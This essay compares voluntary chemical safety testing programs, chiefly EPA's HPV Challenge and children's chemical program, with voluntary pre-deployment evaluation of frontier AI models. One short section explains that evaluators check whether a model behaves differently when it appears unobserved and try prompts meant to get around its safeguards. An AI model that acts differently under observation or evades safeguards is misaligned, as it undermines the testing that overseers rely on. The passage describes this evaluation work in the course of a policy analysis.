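# What voluntary chemical testing programs predict for voluntary AI model testing

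## What were the voluntary chemical testing programs, and why compare AI testing with them?

In a voluntary testing program, a public body asks producers to test or report on their products, though no law requires them to. Between 1998 and 2008, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started three such programs for industrial chemicals, and the British environment department started one. Auditors and outside groups later counted the companies that joined and the data they submitted, so there are figures on how producers responded when a government requested safety data but did not require it.

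Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face similar requests. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates some of these models by agreement with their developers.

In both cases, the producer knows the most about the product. A chemical company knows what it makes, how much, who buys it and what its own toxicologists have found, and an AI developer has the model and its training history. If the product is dangerous, much of the harm falls on workers, customers and strangers. The public authority that wants the product tested cannot easily order the tests.

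*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* extends the comparison to harms, arguing that some will be acute and visible, others may build up at low doses, and nobody will be able to name the individual victims. The essay also fairly warns that whoever picks an analogy for AI is arguing about who should be in charge of it. Comparing AI with chemicals implies that an agency like EPA should be. But the chemical programs can help answer the narrower question of what companies do when such an agency asks for testing and has little power to require it.

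### Why EPA could not simply order the tests

The main United States law on industrial chemicals is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). In it, Congress declared that the companies that make and process chemicals should produce adequate data on them. But it did not create a standing duty to test. For each chemical, EPA had to use section 4 of the act to issue a test rule, a regulation that compels producers to test that chemical. Until Congress amended the act in 2016, the U.S. Code's *Testing of chemical substances and mixtures* (2010) set out the steps roughly as follows.

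1. EPA had to find a reason for concern, and there were two routes. Under the risk route, it had to find that making, using or disposing of the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Under the exposure route, it had to find that companies made the chemical in substantial quantities, and that either a lot of it was likely to reach the environment or people had significant or substantial exposure to it.
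2. EPA had to find that existing data were too thin to determine or predict the chemical's effects.
3. EPA had to find that testing was necessary to get the missing data.
4. EPA had to put these findings into a regulation, which meant proposing it, taking written and oral comments and publishing the findings with the final text.

Manufacturers could then go to a federal appeals court, which would strike the rule down if "substantial evidence" did not support it.

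According to *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007), EPA had to make formal findings about a chemical's risk or exposure before it could require testing, typically with little or no data to base them on. Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense, called this a Catch-22.

Issuing a single test rule could take years. 2-Ethylhexanoic acid is a colorless liquid that factories use up entirely in making other products, and its rule took two and a half years from priority listing to final version. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a committee of federal scientists marked the chemical for priority testing in May 1984, partly because its structure resembles that of chemicals known to cause cancer in test animals. EPA held two public meetings, proposed a rule in May 1985, took comments,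 held another meeting and issued the final rule in November 1986.

Much of the dispute was about whether workers' skin touched the acid. No finished product contained it, so EPA based its case for human exposure on skin contact among some 400 workers, who handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. The manufacturers commissioned a survey of glove use and a study of how well gloves kept the acid out, to show that workers were not touching it. EPA criticized the methods of both, and the manufacturers sued. EPA received the last test results in June 1988, when the court had still not ruled. Getting the three studies of this one chemical had taken four years.

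The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA that October. It held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting an unreasonable risk, and that it could infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical. Two years later, another appeals court largely upheld a test rule for the solvent cumene that EPA had issued under the exposure route, according to the summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990).

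So the Catch-22 was not airtight. EPA could base its suspicion on what similar chemicals did to animals, and the exposure route called for no evidence of toxicity at all. (The lower standard was easy to forget. As late as 2011 the EPA Office of Inspector General, in *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011), summarized section 4 as covering a chemical that "presents" an unreasonable risk. That is the tougher test for restricting a chemical, not the one for ordering a study of it.)

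The bigger obstacle was probably the labor each rule required. EPA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that a test rule took 2 to 10 years to finish and that exposure information was particularly hard to get. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) also repeats a 1994 estimate that issuing one rule cost EPA between about $68,500 and $234,000. Those are modest sums for a federal agency to spend on one chemical, but EPA had thousands to get through.

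By 2005 EPA had issued test rules for 185 chemicals, equal to about 0.3 percent of the roughly 62,000 in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. EPA obtained somewhat more data than this figure suggests. Companies had signed consent agreements to test about 60 more chemicals, and GAO describes about 250 others for which EPA formally decided against testing. In a number of those cases, EPA had begun a rule or a negotiation, and companies or other organizations supplied the data before it finished. A backstop is a legal power that an authority can use against firms that stay out of a voluntary program or fail to deliver. These cases suggest that even a slow backstop could sometimes produce data without a final rule.

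Chemical industry representatives disagreed that the law was the problem. They told GAO that EPA could use section 8 of TSCA to demand whatever data companies already held, then write test rules for the remaining gaps. EPA officials answered that the first step alone could take months or years. John Stephenson, the GAO director responsible for the audit, agreed with EPA on the basic point. He told the Senate in *Chemical Regulation* (2006) that the act placed the costly and slow work of getting data on the agency, instead of requiring companies to develop and submit the data themselves.

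EPA had tried to avoid section 4 rulemaking before, by negotiating voluntary testing agreements with manufacturers from 1979. In 1984, a federal court in New York held that these agreements could not replace a rule for chemicals that the committee of federal scientists had designated for testing. In 1986, EPA replaced them with consent agreements, which it considers enforceable but which generally bind only the companies that sign them.

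### The four programs

In 1998, EPA reviewed the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It checked for six basic kinds of information that governments had agreed were necessary for a first screening. GAO reports that EPA found all six for about 7 percent of the chemicals and none for 43 percent.

EPA launched the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge that year with Environmental Defense and two industry associations, the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute. An HPV chemical is one that companies produce in or import into the United States in amounts of at least one million pounds a year, and the program listed about 2,800. According to EPA's *Basic Information* page on the program, manufacturers and importers agreed to "sponsor" chemicals. A sponsor is a company or group of companies that promises to supply the requested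 data, and a chemical without a sponsor is called an orphan.

Sponsors were asked for a base set, the basic hazard tests that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had agreed on. They did not have to run every test. They could submit studies they already had, or estimate a hazard from test results on similar chemicals, a method called read-across, and run new tests only where neither was adequate. They could also work through a parallel international program instead of directly with EPA. Either way, Denison notes, the final data were due by the end of 2004, and EPA was to publish everything by the end of 2005.

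Several companies often make the same chemical, and one set of test results serves them all. Under a test rule, a company that relied on a competitor's tests had to pay a fair share of the cost. Nobody could make it pay in a voluntary program, so it could free-ride by enjoying the program's benefits while leaving the costs to others. EPA's fallback was to require testing under section 4, but that process was slow, which was why a voluntary program had been attractive.

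The Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, which EPA announced in December 2000, was much smaller and more demanding. EPA picked 23 chemicals that researchers had found in human tissue, food, drinking water or air, and asked their makers and importers for enough data to judge the risk to children. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes three tiers of increasingly detailed studies. After each of the first two tiers, EPA would decide whether it needed more data, and the sponsor would decide whether to volunteer for the next tier.

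The other two programs covered nanoscale materials, which are engineered at dimensions of billionths of a meter and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In 2006, Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) asked companies, importers, users and research groups to report whatever data they had on such materials. The scheme was to run until September 2008, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. EPA started its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) describes a "basic" part, which asked for existing data within six months, and an "in-depth" part, which invited companies to produce new data under a plan agreed with the agency.

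Some respondents to the British government's consultation had wanted reporting to be mandatory from the start. Defra (2006) replied that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify that, and that the voluntary scheme was one of its ways of gathering evidence. This reasoning was circular in much the same way, although British officials had no equivalent of section 4 that required it.

Most of these programs covered chemicals that were already on sale. EPA drew up the HPV list from production figures for 1990, eight years before the program began. The nanomaterial schemes were more mixed, and EPA's accepted both new and existing substances. The AI evaluations discussed here take place before release, so the comparison is only partial. A closer counterpart in chemical law is the notice that a company must send EPA 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice had to include any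 test data the company already had, but the company did not have to run any tests. The difference in timing matters most when results are late, because people simply continue to be exposed to an established chemical, whereas an AI developer has already made the release decision without the evaluation.

### What happens in a pre-deployment evaluation

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behavior before its developer releases it. Evaluators give a finished or nearly finished version of the model tasks that stand in for a feared harm. They may check whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. They also try prompts meant to get around its safeguards. They compare the results with those of earlier models, or with a threshold the developer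 set in advance. The developer then decides whether to release the model, add protections or wait. The developer's own staff usually do much of this work, sometimes alongside a government body or a private testing group. The public learns of the results mostly from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

### Measuring whether a voluntary program works

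Denison graded the HPV Challenge separately on sponsorship, delivery, quality and public access, because a program can do well on one and badly on another. Three similar measures can apply to both chemicals and AI models.

How comprehensive a program is depends on the share of eligible products it covers and, for each product, the share of relevant hazards it covers. A developer that has every model tested for help with biological weapons, but none for help with hacking, covers all of its products but only some of the relevant hazards.

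Test data are timely if they arrive before the decision they should inform, and we measure timeliness as the number of days between the two. For an AI model, the decision is the release. The HPV Challenge had no single decision of that kind, so we use its own deadlines instead. Compulsory testing does not guarantee timely data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, under a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI, developers could release a model anyway if CAISI had not finished by a deadline.

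Results are credible if outsiders can check them. They can if the methods and findings are public in enough detail to criticize, or if someone independent of the producer has had access to the product or the underlying data. The HPV Challenge was designed to allow outside scrutiny, since EPA posted sponsors' test plans for public comment. Defra instead promised to keep submissions confidential unless their owners agreed otherwise, and to publish general quarterly updates. An outsider could learn from the updates that data had come in, but could hardly judge their quality.

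The coverage of products needs one further measure, because a promise to supply data is easy to mistake for data. The delivery rate is the share of all eligible products for which the promised data arrived:

delivery rate = share of eligible products sponsored × share of sponsored products delivered

Suppose a program covers 100 products, companies sponsor 80 of them, and complete data arrive for 60. The delivery rate is 60 percent, but the organizers could truthfully announce 80 percent participation even though 40 products lack complete data.

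The delivery rate depends on what counts as eligible. Some chemicals dropped off the HPV list when their production appeared to fall, and excluding them raises the rate without any new studies. The nanomaterials program had no list because EPA chose not to draw firm boundaries around what companies might report, so any delivery rate for that program rests on an estimate of how many materials were on the market. For AI, the rate depends on which models qualify as frontier models, and a developer that can choose which of its models to submit has some influence over it.

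It also matters who decides that a product's data are complete. In the HPV Challenge, the sponsor decided first, and EPA checked later.

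## How much of its promise did the High Production Volume Challenge keep?

By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had sent in what they considered complete data for 959 of the 2,164 chemicals that the HPV Challenge still covered, or about 44 percent. Companies had promised data for almost twice as many chemicals as they delivered.

The count comes from Denison, who worked for Environmental Defense (now Environmental Defense Fund again), which was not neutral. It had helped EPA launch the program, and it also wanted Congress to reform TSCA, a case that a disappointing voluntary program helped make. But Denison took his counts from files EPA had posted online, and they fit reasonably well with the figures EPA published in 2004. His organization's judgments of quality are easier to dispute.

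### How a chemical moved through the program

Charles Auer, who directed EPA's toxics office, explained in *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* in 2005 that the agency started with high-volume chemicals because it used volume as a rough substitute for exposure.

A company joined by sending EPA a letter that named a technical contact, the chemicals it would sponsor and the year it would send its first documents. EPA originally wanted these letters by March 1999, then extended the deadline to December 26, 2000. By July 2004, 401 companies and 103 consortia were sponsoring chemicals directly with EPA. Dozens of oil companies appear on EPA's list with exactly 392 chemicals each, presumably because they belonged to the same petroleum group.

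The sponsor then looked for existing studies and wrote a "robust summary" of each one, which was supposed to let a qualified reader judge the study without seeing the full report. The summaries came with a test plan, in which the sponsor went through the base set item by item and proposed how to fill each gap.

EPA posted these documents online, and anyone could comment on them for 120 days. It asked sponsors not to start new tests until the comment period ended, and to answer EPA's comments within 60 days. Sponsors could reject the comments. They then ran the tests they had chosen and were to submit a final data set by the end of 2004.

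At the launch, EPA estimated the full cost of a base set at $250,000 per chemical if no data existed. Testing one chemical would also take about 60 fish and up to 2,480 mammals if the sponsor ran each test separately, according to *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012).

Sponsors could instead use the international route. The International Council of Chemical Associations, an industry body, had promised in 1998 to supply base sets for 1,000 chemicals through an existing OECD program. A sponsor on this route gathered the data, filled the gaps and drafted an assessment report, but did not have to submit a test plan or take public comments. One OECD government, acting as "sponsor country," reviewed the draft. Representatives of the other member countries then discussed it at a meeting, and the OECD published the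 report once they agreed.

The final check was stricter than EPA's because governments had to agree on the assessment before it counted as finished. But the public saw nothing until late in the process, and the sponsor could get stuck waiting for a government.

### The count in July 2007

EPA's original list had 2,782 chemicals. It removed 425 of them, either at the start or along the way:

- 327 because companies no longer made or imported them in high volumes
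- 53 because they were polymers or inorganic chemicals that EPA had listed by mistake
- 45 because the base set would have added nothing to what was known (nearly all were natural products such as sugars and oils)

OECD governments had taken on another 193 chemicals, which left 2,164 for industry. Companies sponsored 1,899 of these, or 88 percent, and the other 265 were orphans. Denison usually gives the orphans as 10 percent, which is their share of the original list, but they made up 12 percent of the chemicals still in the program.

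| | Direct route | International route | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 1,165 | 734 | 1,899 |
| First submission received | 1,134 (97%) | 381 (52%) | 1,515 (80%) |
| Final submission received | 629 (54%) | 330 (45%) | 959 (51%) |

The delivery rate follows from the sponsorship and final submission figures:

88 percent sponsored × 51 percent of those delivered ≈ 44 percent

If the 327 chemicals that had dropped below the volume threshold still counted as eligible, the rate would be 38 percent.

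Denison was fairly generous about what counted as final. On the direct route, he accepted any indication from the sponsor that it considered its data complete, even if EPA had not yet received or posted a final submission. But data kept arriving after his count. Bishop and colleagues found that EPA was still posting documents in May 2012, so the eventual delivery rate was presumably higher than 44 percent. It could not have passed 88 percent unless companies adopted more of the orphans.

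### Why EPA and the industry reported more than 2,200 chemicals

EPA's official figures looked better. *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, published in late 2004, reported 2,222 sponsored chemicals, 1,371 on the direct route and 851 on the international one. The agency wrote that participation had "exceeded all expectations." Against a list of about 2,800 chemicals, 2,222 looks like 79 percent.

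But according to an appendix to the same report, the total included sponsored chemicals that were not on the list. In January of that year, Environmental Defense Fund (2004) had counted 1,916 sponsored chemicals on the list, or 69 percent of it.

By July 2007, companies were sponsoring 373 chemicals from outside the list. Of these, 101 had appeared in a later round of production reports, from 1994. The other 272 were not HPV chemicals, and most were in the program because a sponsor had grouped them with listed chemicals. With the 1,899 on the list, the total was 2,272.

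Collecting data on the extra chemicals was reasonable and helped sponsors build categories. But it did nothing to close the gap in the original list, so the extra chemicals do not belong in that list's participation rate.

The larger figure is still in use. EPA's *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*, a web page last updated in April 2026, cites more than 2,200 "HPV chemicals." Others have used the figure as the number of chemicals with data. According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council was claiming by 2007 that the Challenge was finished and had provided complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. A later scientific article, *Development of Screening Tools for the Interpretation of Chemical Biomonitoring Data*, likewise describes data on approximately 2,200 chemicals as submitted. More data had come in by then, but 2,200 was the number of chemicals companies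 had promised data for.

### What sponsors sent instead of new tests

Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the data points in the base set, according to EPA. They relied on existing experiments for another 50 to 60 percent and proposed to estimate the rest with computer models or by read-across from similar chemicals.

Bishop and colleagues later examined 428 test plans covering 1,420 chemicals. They looked only at the kinds of data that could require tests on live vertebrates, and found even heavier use of read-across. Read-across met 55 percent of these requirements, existing results met 27 percent, and new animal tests met 6.6 percent. In most of the remaining cases, sponsors argued that a test was pointless or impossible. The maker of butyllithium, for example, pointed out that the chemical's strong reaction with air, moisture and animal tissue made any useful experiment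 impossible.

To use read-across on a group of chemicals, a sponsor first has to explain why their effects should follow a pattern. The usual reason is that their structures are similar. By 2004, 81 percent of the chemicals in test plans were in such a group, called a category. If the category is sound, read-across saves money and animals with little loss of accuracy. If it is not, an untested chemical can look as harmless as the tested chemicals in its category when it is more toxic.

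Sponsors could propose few tests and still keep the promise. In October 1999, after protests from animal protection groups, EPA wrote to all participants telling them to use existing data as far as possible and to group related chemicals. Bishop and colleagues, who all worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, estimated that separate tests for every requirement would have used about 3.5 million animals. The program used about 127,000, which they still thought was too many. Denison thought sponsors had tested too little.

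The American Chemistry Council's own cost figure does support Denison. It had said that the Challenge would cost industry $500 million. At EPA's estimate of $250,000 per chemical, that would have paid for testing 2,000 chemicals from scratch, more than companies sponsored from the list. Either the industry had expected to do far more testing than it did, or it had overstated the cost.

### What reviewers thought of the test plans

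By July 2007, EPA and Environmental Defense had between them reviewed 404 first submissions. At least one of them wanted more tests or information for 336 (83 percent). They disagreed with the sponsor's justification for nearly half of the proposed categories they reviewed.

The 83 percent is a broad measure. It includes plans in which a study was clearly unreliable and plans in which the sponsor had left out details and might not have needed another test. A plan counted even if only Environmental Defense objected to it.

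Bishop and colleagues counted 154 animal tests that EPA recommended and sponsors had not proposed. Sponsors agreed to 75 and declined 79. The 75 may be too high, because when a sponsor had not responded, Bishop and colleagues counted the tests EPA had recommended as agreed to. When EPA asked for a new developmental study of the ionone derivatives, a group of flavor and fragrance chemicals, the sponsor sent a fuller analysis of a 1986 hamster study it had already cited.

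Sponsors resisted testing, but they also ran 12 animal tests that EPA had told them were unnecessary. In both cases, EPA could comment on a test plan but could not make the sponsor follow its advice.

Environmental Defense gave each first submission it reviewed a grade from A to F. The two toxicologists who wrote most of its comments assigned the grades. George Lucier had directed the Environmental Toxicology Program at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and Hazel Matthews had headed the chemistry section of the National Toxicology Program. They graded the summaries and the test plan, so a high grade meant that a sponsor had documented its existing data well and had a sensible plan for filling the gaps. The grades did not cover the safety of the chemical or the quality of the final data.

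| Year of comments | Average grade (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.4 |
| 2002 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 2.4 |
| 2004 | 2.4 |
| 2005 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 1.8 |

That is roughly a fall from B-plus to C-minus. The comparison calls for caution because both graders worked on behalf of one advocacy group and could have become stricter over time. The lowest grades also apply to a small part of the program. Sponsors had submitted 353 test plans by July 2004 and submitted only about 75 more by January 2010.

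A plausible explanation for the decline is that companies with good data and experienced staff went first, and those with less of either waited. If so, anyone who judged the Challenge by its first year or two would have expected too much of it.

### What EPA found when it checked the final data

Sponsors could improve their work after the comments, and Denison acknowledged that many probably had. His 2007 audit could not establish how good the final data were, because EPA had only begun to check them.

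In December 2006, EPA ran an automated screening of 755 chemicals to decide which ones needed attention first. It could not assign 272 of them, or 36 percent, to a priority group, partly because the data were incomplete or ambiguous, though some of those data sets were not yet final.

In September 2007, EPA began publishing "hazard characterizations" of individual chemicals and categories. In each one, the agency summarized the submitted data, evaluated their quality and completeness, and gave its own view of the hazard, according to EPA's *About HPV Chemical Hazard Characterizations*. Denison (2008) reviewed the first 89 in *Environmental Defense Fund's Comments on ChAMP* and found that EPA had identified gaps in 27 of them, or 30 percent. Sponsors had presented all of these data sets as final. In 2009, when EPA had covered several hundred chemicals, Denison's *ChAMP* again put the share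 at about 30 percent.

If 30 percent of the final submissions counted in July 2007 had gaps, the delivery rate for complete data was roughly 31 percent rather than 44. This estimate is rough because one characterization can cover a whole category of chemicals, a gap may be a single missing item, and the submissions EPA reviewed first may not have been typical.

EPA did little about the gaps. At the launch, it had promised to take whatever steps were needed to get a full set of screening data on every HPV chemical. By 2009, it had not begun any rulemaking to fill the gaps it had found. Even for chemicals it ranked as medium or high priority, it only "encouraged" companies to send whatever information they had. Denison objected most to EPA's practice of rating chemicals with missing data as low or moderate hazards. EPA did rank eight chemicals as high priority because their sponsors had never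 followed through, which left it with no hazard data on them.

The agency replaced this review effort in 2009, after completing 786 hazard characterizations. It had agreed to cover about 1,200 chemicals by the end of that year, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2009).

Even a complete base set was only enough for a first screening. The set, which the OECD had adopted in 1989, did not cover hormone disruption or harm to the developing nervous system. The Challenge also did not ask companies how people came into contact with their chemicals, which EPA would need to know to estimate risk. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (2013) found that EPA lacked the necessary toxicity and exposure data for 58 of the 83 chemicals it had selected for risk assessment. GAO was not evaluating the Challenge, but its finding gives some idea of how much remained unknown after screening.

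### Late sponsors, late reviews and no official tracker

In July 2007, 940 sponsored chemicals still had no final data. The data were at least a year and a half late, but the exact delay is unclear. A timeline in EPA's 2004 report gives sponsors until the end of 2005 to submit everything, while an appendix has them completing new tests by the end of 2004.

The direct route had 31 chemicals without even a first submission, which had been due in 2003, and the international route had 353. Denison concedes that sponsors on the international route had less control over timing, because a government usually had to review their draft first.

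EPA also fell behind. It commented on more than 90 percent of first submissions, and in the early years usually within about the allotted 120 days. But by July 2007, it had not commented on any of the latest 31 submissions whose comment period had ended, and it was more than six months late on 21 of them. These delays gave sponsors that wanted EPA's opinion before paying for a test good reason to wait.

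EPA had also planned to open a searchable database of the results in late 2004 or early 2005, but did not open it until April 2006. A year later, it held information on 873 chemicals. Users could not readily tell first submissions from final ones, and sponsors had reported the same kind of test result in different units.

The program's progress was even harder to follow. EPA had promised that the public could track it online, and the chemical industry had promised to run a tracking system but gave up after some early attempts. EPA published status reports in 2001 and 2004, along with a long table of commitments. When Denison audited the program, EPA had not updated the table since January 2006.

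Environmental Defense built its own tracker, a spreadsheet that it updated 17 times in three years. The July 2007 figures come from that spreadsheet. Without it, the public would have known how many chemicals companies had sponsored, but probably not how many data sets had arrived.

### Chemicals that reached high volume later

EPA hoped the Challenge would lead companies to test chemicals without being asked. It expected that "the testing of new HPV chemicals will become routine."

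Production reports for 2002 showed that more than 700 chemicals had reached the HPV threshold since the Challenge began. EPA, Environmental Defense and the American Chemistry Council jointly identified 574 that no existing program covered. In 2005, the council and other industry associations announced an Extended HPV Program for these chemicals, which they designed with little involvement from EPA or outside groups. Companies were to commit by December 2005 and submit their data between 2006 and 2010. The new program was more ambitious than the Challenge in one respect, because companies were also to provide information on use and exposure.

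Companies sponsored 231 of the 574 chemicals, or 40 percent, compared with 88 percent in the original program. When Denison checked the council's website in July 2007, the number of sponsored chemicals had not changed since May 2006, and no data were public. In 2008, he found that companies had published data on "few if any" of the chemicals. Bishop and colleagues report that some data had reached EPA by 2012, but many global manufacturers had turned their attention to the European Union's new mandatory chemicals law.

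Companies had not been publishing much on their own either. EPA looked at 286 chemicals that had first reached high volume in the 2002 reports and found that 58 percent had no public data on any of six basic kinds of hazard information. The figure for the original list had been 43 percent in 1998. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the new chemicals had been high-volume products for less time, but there is no sign in these numbers that testing had become routine.

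### The case for the Challenge

EPA and the industry could fairly answer that mandatory testing had produced much less. EPA had used its legal powers to obtain testing of roughly 200 chemicals in almost three decades. In less than nine years, the Challenge produced first submissions for more than 1,500 chemicals and about 950 data sets that sponsors considered final. Even Denison, who gave the industry an overall D and EPA a C-minus, wrote that no earlier effort had made basic hazard information public for so many chemicals so quickly. He also praised the open comment process, although few besides his own organization and animal protection groups used it.

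The comparison makes the Challenge look somewhat better than it was, because a test rule produced new experiments on a named chemical, while the Challenge mostly produced summaries of old experiments and estimates based on them. Bishop and colleagues counted 349 new animal tests across the 1,420 chemicals they studied, or about one for every four chemicals.

The old experiments were still valuable. Of the roughly 11,600 existing studies that sponsors had reported by 2004, about 6,800, or 59 percent, had not been public before. EPA reasonably called this a major success. Companies had been holding thousands of safety studies that regulators, workers and customers could not read, and a voluntary request was enough to get them to release summaries.

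According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council went further, claiming that there had never been any "toxic ignorance" because companies had the data all along. The unpublished studies give that claim some support, but sponsors offered them for only about a third of the data points. Sponsors filled most of the other gaps left by published studies with estimates they made for the program.

The Challenge was best at getting companies to release information they already had. It was much less successful at getting them to run new tests or meet a deadline, and EPA had little to threaten them with when they did not.

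In *Obstructing Authority* (2006), Kathleen Roberts of the American Chemistry Council argued that voluntary submissions were much faster than rulemaking and more efficient for both companies and EPA. Lynn Goldman, a former senior EPA official, agreed about the speed but added that companies knew EPA was "quite gun-shy" about using the Toxic Substances Control Act, which left it in a very weak position to negotiate. By July 2007, EPA had test rules in force for 16 of the 265 "orphans", the chemicals no company had volunteered to sponsor.

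## Why did the children's health and nanomaterial programs collect so little?

Sponsors made the final decision about which new tests to run in both the HPV Challenge and the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program. By 2011, EPA had asked the children's program's sponsors for further studies of seven chemicals and received none.

### Three tiers, one commitment at a time

EPA took its list of tests from a set its advisers had developed for pesticides in food. An outside scientific panel considered it appropriate to treat the whole list as a single tier. But EPA's *Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program* (2000), the notice that launched the program, split the list into three tiers. Some people at EPA's public meetings had wanted the more demanding studies to wait until basic results gave cause for concern, and the agency wanted to "ensure the participation of industry sponsors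 in a voluntary program."

Environmental Defense Fund (2001) complained that EPA had given in to industry pressure. Groups on that side had trouble even taking part in the planning. The Children's Environmental Health Network recalls in *Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program* that it was hard to find qualified people with time to read the proposals and attend the meetings.

| Tier | Main health studies | Time EPA allowed per test |
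|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same basic tests as in the HPV Challenge | 18 months |
| 2 | Longer-term toxicity, fertility, development before birth, the immune system, how the body processes the chemical | 12 to 29 months |
| 3 | Cancer, the nervous system, the developing nervous system | 21 to 60 months |

Tier 1 included a rough screen for reproductive and developmental harm. Tiers 2 and 3 contained the full studies of harm before birth and to a child's developing brain, which were the main reason to have a separate children's program.

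At each tier, the sponsor reported what it knew about the chemical's hazards, children's exposure to it and the size of the risk. In the first two tiers, it also said what data it thought were missing. A contractor then brought together a panel of scientists to discuss the submission in public. EPA called this "peer consultation" rather than peer review because the panel included scientists from industry and advocacy groups. EPA considered the panel's views and announced what it needed from the next tier.

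Sponsors then had four months to volunteer again. EPA said that if they declined, another company could take over the chemical, even one that had skipped Tier 1. The launch notice said that commitments were "not enforceable agreements or contracts" and sponsors could withdraw at any time.

So a company could join without agreeing to any of the expensive studies, and decide on them later, when it knew exactly which tests EPA wanted.

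### What happened to the 23 chemicals

By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 consortia had volunteered to sponsor 20 of the 23 chemicals. The American Chemistry Council called this "an industry-wide commitment," quoted in WaterWorld's *Chemistry businesses volunteer for EPA pilot program on children's health* (2001). Ten years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General traced what had happened to each chemical.

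| Outcome by 2011 | Number | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 3 | Ethylene dibromide, chlorobenzene, m-dichlorobenzene |
| Sponsored, but no Tier 1 submission | 5 | p-Dichlorobenzene, ethylene dichloride, trichloroethylene, tetrachloroethylene, alpha-pinene |
| Panel met, but EPA never announced a decision | 2 | p-Dioxane, ethylbenzene |
| EPA asked for more studies and received none | 7 | Benzene, toluene, o-xylene, m-xylene, three brominated flame retardants |
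| EPA needed nothing more | 6 | Acetone, methyl ethyl ketone, vinylidene chloride, decane, undecane, dodecane |

Companies sponsored 87 percent of the chemicals and took 65 percent to the panel. EPA ended up with enough data on six chemicals, or 26 percent, where "enough" means only that EPA had no further questions for the sponsor. EPA had not assessed the risk to children from any of the six.

EPA told the Inspector General that one of the three chemicals without a sponsor was a pesticide, which TSCA does not cover, and that companies no longer produced the other two. If those three never belonged on the list, the delivery rate rises to 30 percent.

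EPA included the three flame retardants because a Swedish study found rising levels of that class of chemicals in breast milk. The sponsors of two of them declined further testing because they were about to stop making and importing them. For the third, EPA tried to negotiate an enforceable testing agreement, and the sponsor promised to take the chemical off the market before EPA could finish a test rule. Withdrawal may well be better for children's health than another study, but it gives parents no information about products already in their homes.

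The sponsors of the remaining four chemicals, benzene, toluene and the two xylenes, declined. The Inspector General does not explain why. Its staff interviewed EPA officials, the American Chemistry Council and Environmental Defense Fund, but they list no interviews with individual sponsors. The four refusals may represent fewer than four separate decisions, since one consortium could sponsor several related chemicals.

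As in the HPV Challenge, the program did best at the start. *VCCEP Pilot* (Williams, Patterson and Briggs, 2006) describes the first nine chemicals to go through the process, including all six on which EPA eventually had enough data. EPA asked for more data on four of the six later chemicals and received none, and it never announced a decision on the other two.

### The Inspector General's explanation

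The Inspector General put most of the blame on EPA, starting with its choice of chemicals. EPA had picked chemicals that already had plenty of data so that they would move quickly to the later tiers. Both environmental and industry groups questioned the choice because these were not the chemicals most likely to harm children.

EPA left out phthalates, a group of chemicals found in some children's toys, because other government bodies were already studying them. It expected to have those bodies' information within a year, but received it four years later. It also left out bisphenol A, which manufacturers commonly used in baby bottles and sippy cups. At the time, bisphenol A did not appear in the human tissue surveys EPA used to select chemicals.

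EPA replied that in 2000 it had no ready source of data on which chemicals affected children more than other people, and it had said so in the launch notice. This is a reasonable defense of the general method but a weaker one for phthalates, because EPA acknowledged in the same notice that children could be exposed to products containing them.

Given the choice of chemicals, EPA would have learned less from the program than it hoped even if every sponsor had cooperated. But that choice does not explain why EPA received so little data. If anything, well-studied chemicals should have made Tier 1 easy, yet the sponsors of five chemicals submitted nothing.

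Delays were part of the problem. The launch notice said how long each test should take, but it set no binding deadline for submissions and no time limit for EPA's own reviews. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to complete Tier 1, three years longer than EPA had expected. EPA took almost three years to decide what else it needed on one of the flame retardants. The agency responded that it had no way to hold sponsors to a schedule in a completely voluntary program. That is true, but it could have kept its own reviews to a schedule.

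The five missing Tier 1 submissions may have another explanation. EPA had paid for the panels that reviewed some of the first chemicals, then suspended the funding. According to EPA, sponsors chose not to submit their remaining assessments once they had to pay for the panels themselves. If that is right, a fairly modest change in who paid lost the program assessments for a quarter of the sponsored chemicals.

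Sponsors also got little in return. EPA posted their technical documents online but did not turn them into advice for parents, and it did little to publicize the companies' work, so a company that volunteered to earn goodwill would have been disappointed.

Finally, EPA never compelled companies to provide the data they didn't volunteer. It had said in the launch notice that it would consider a test rule for any chemical without a sponsor, but it issued none, either for those chemicals or for the ones whose sponsors later dropped out. The Inspector General noted that EPA also had the power to demand companies' unpublished safety studies but did not use it.

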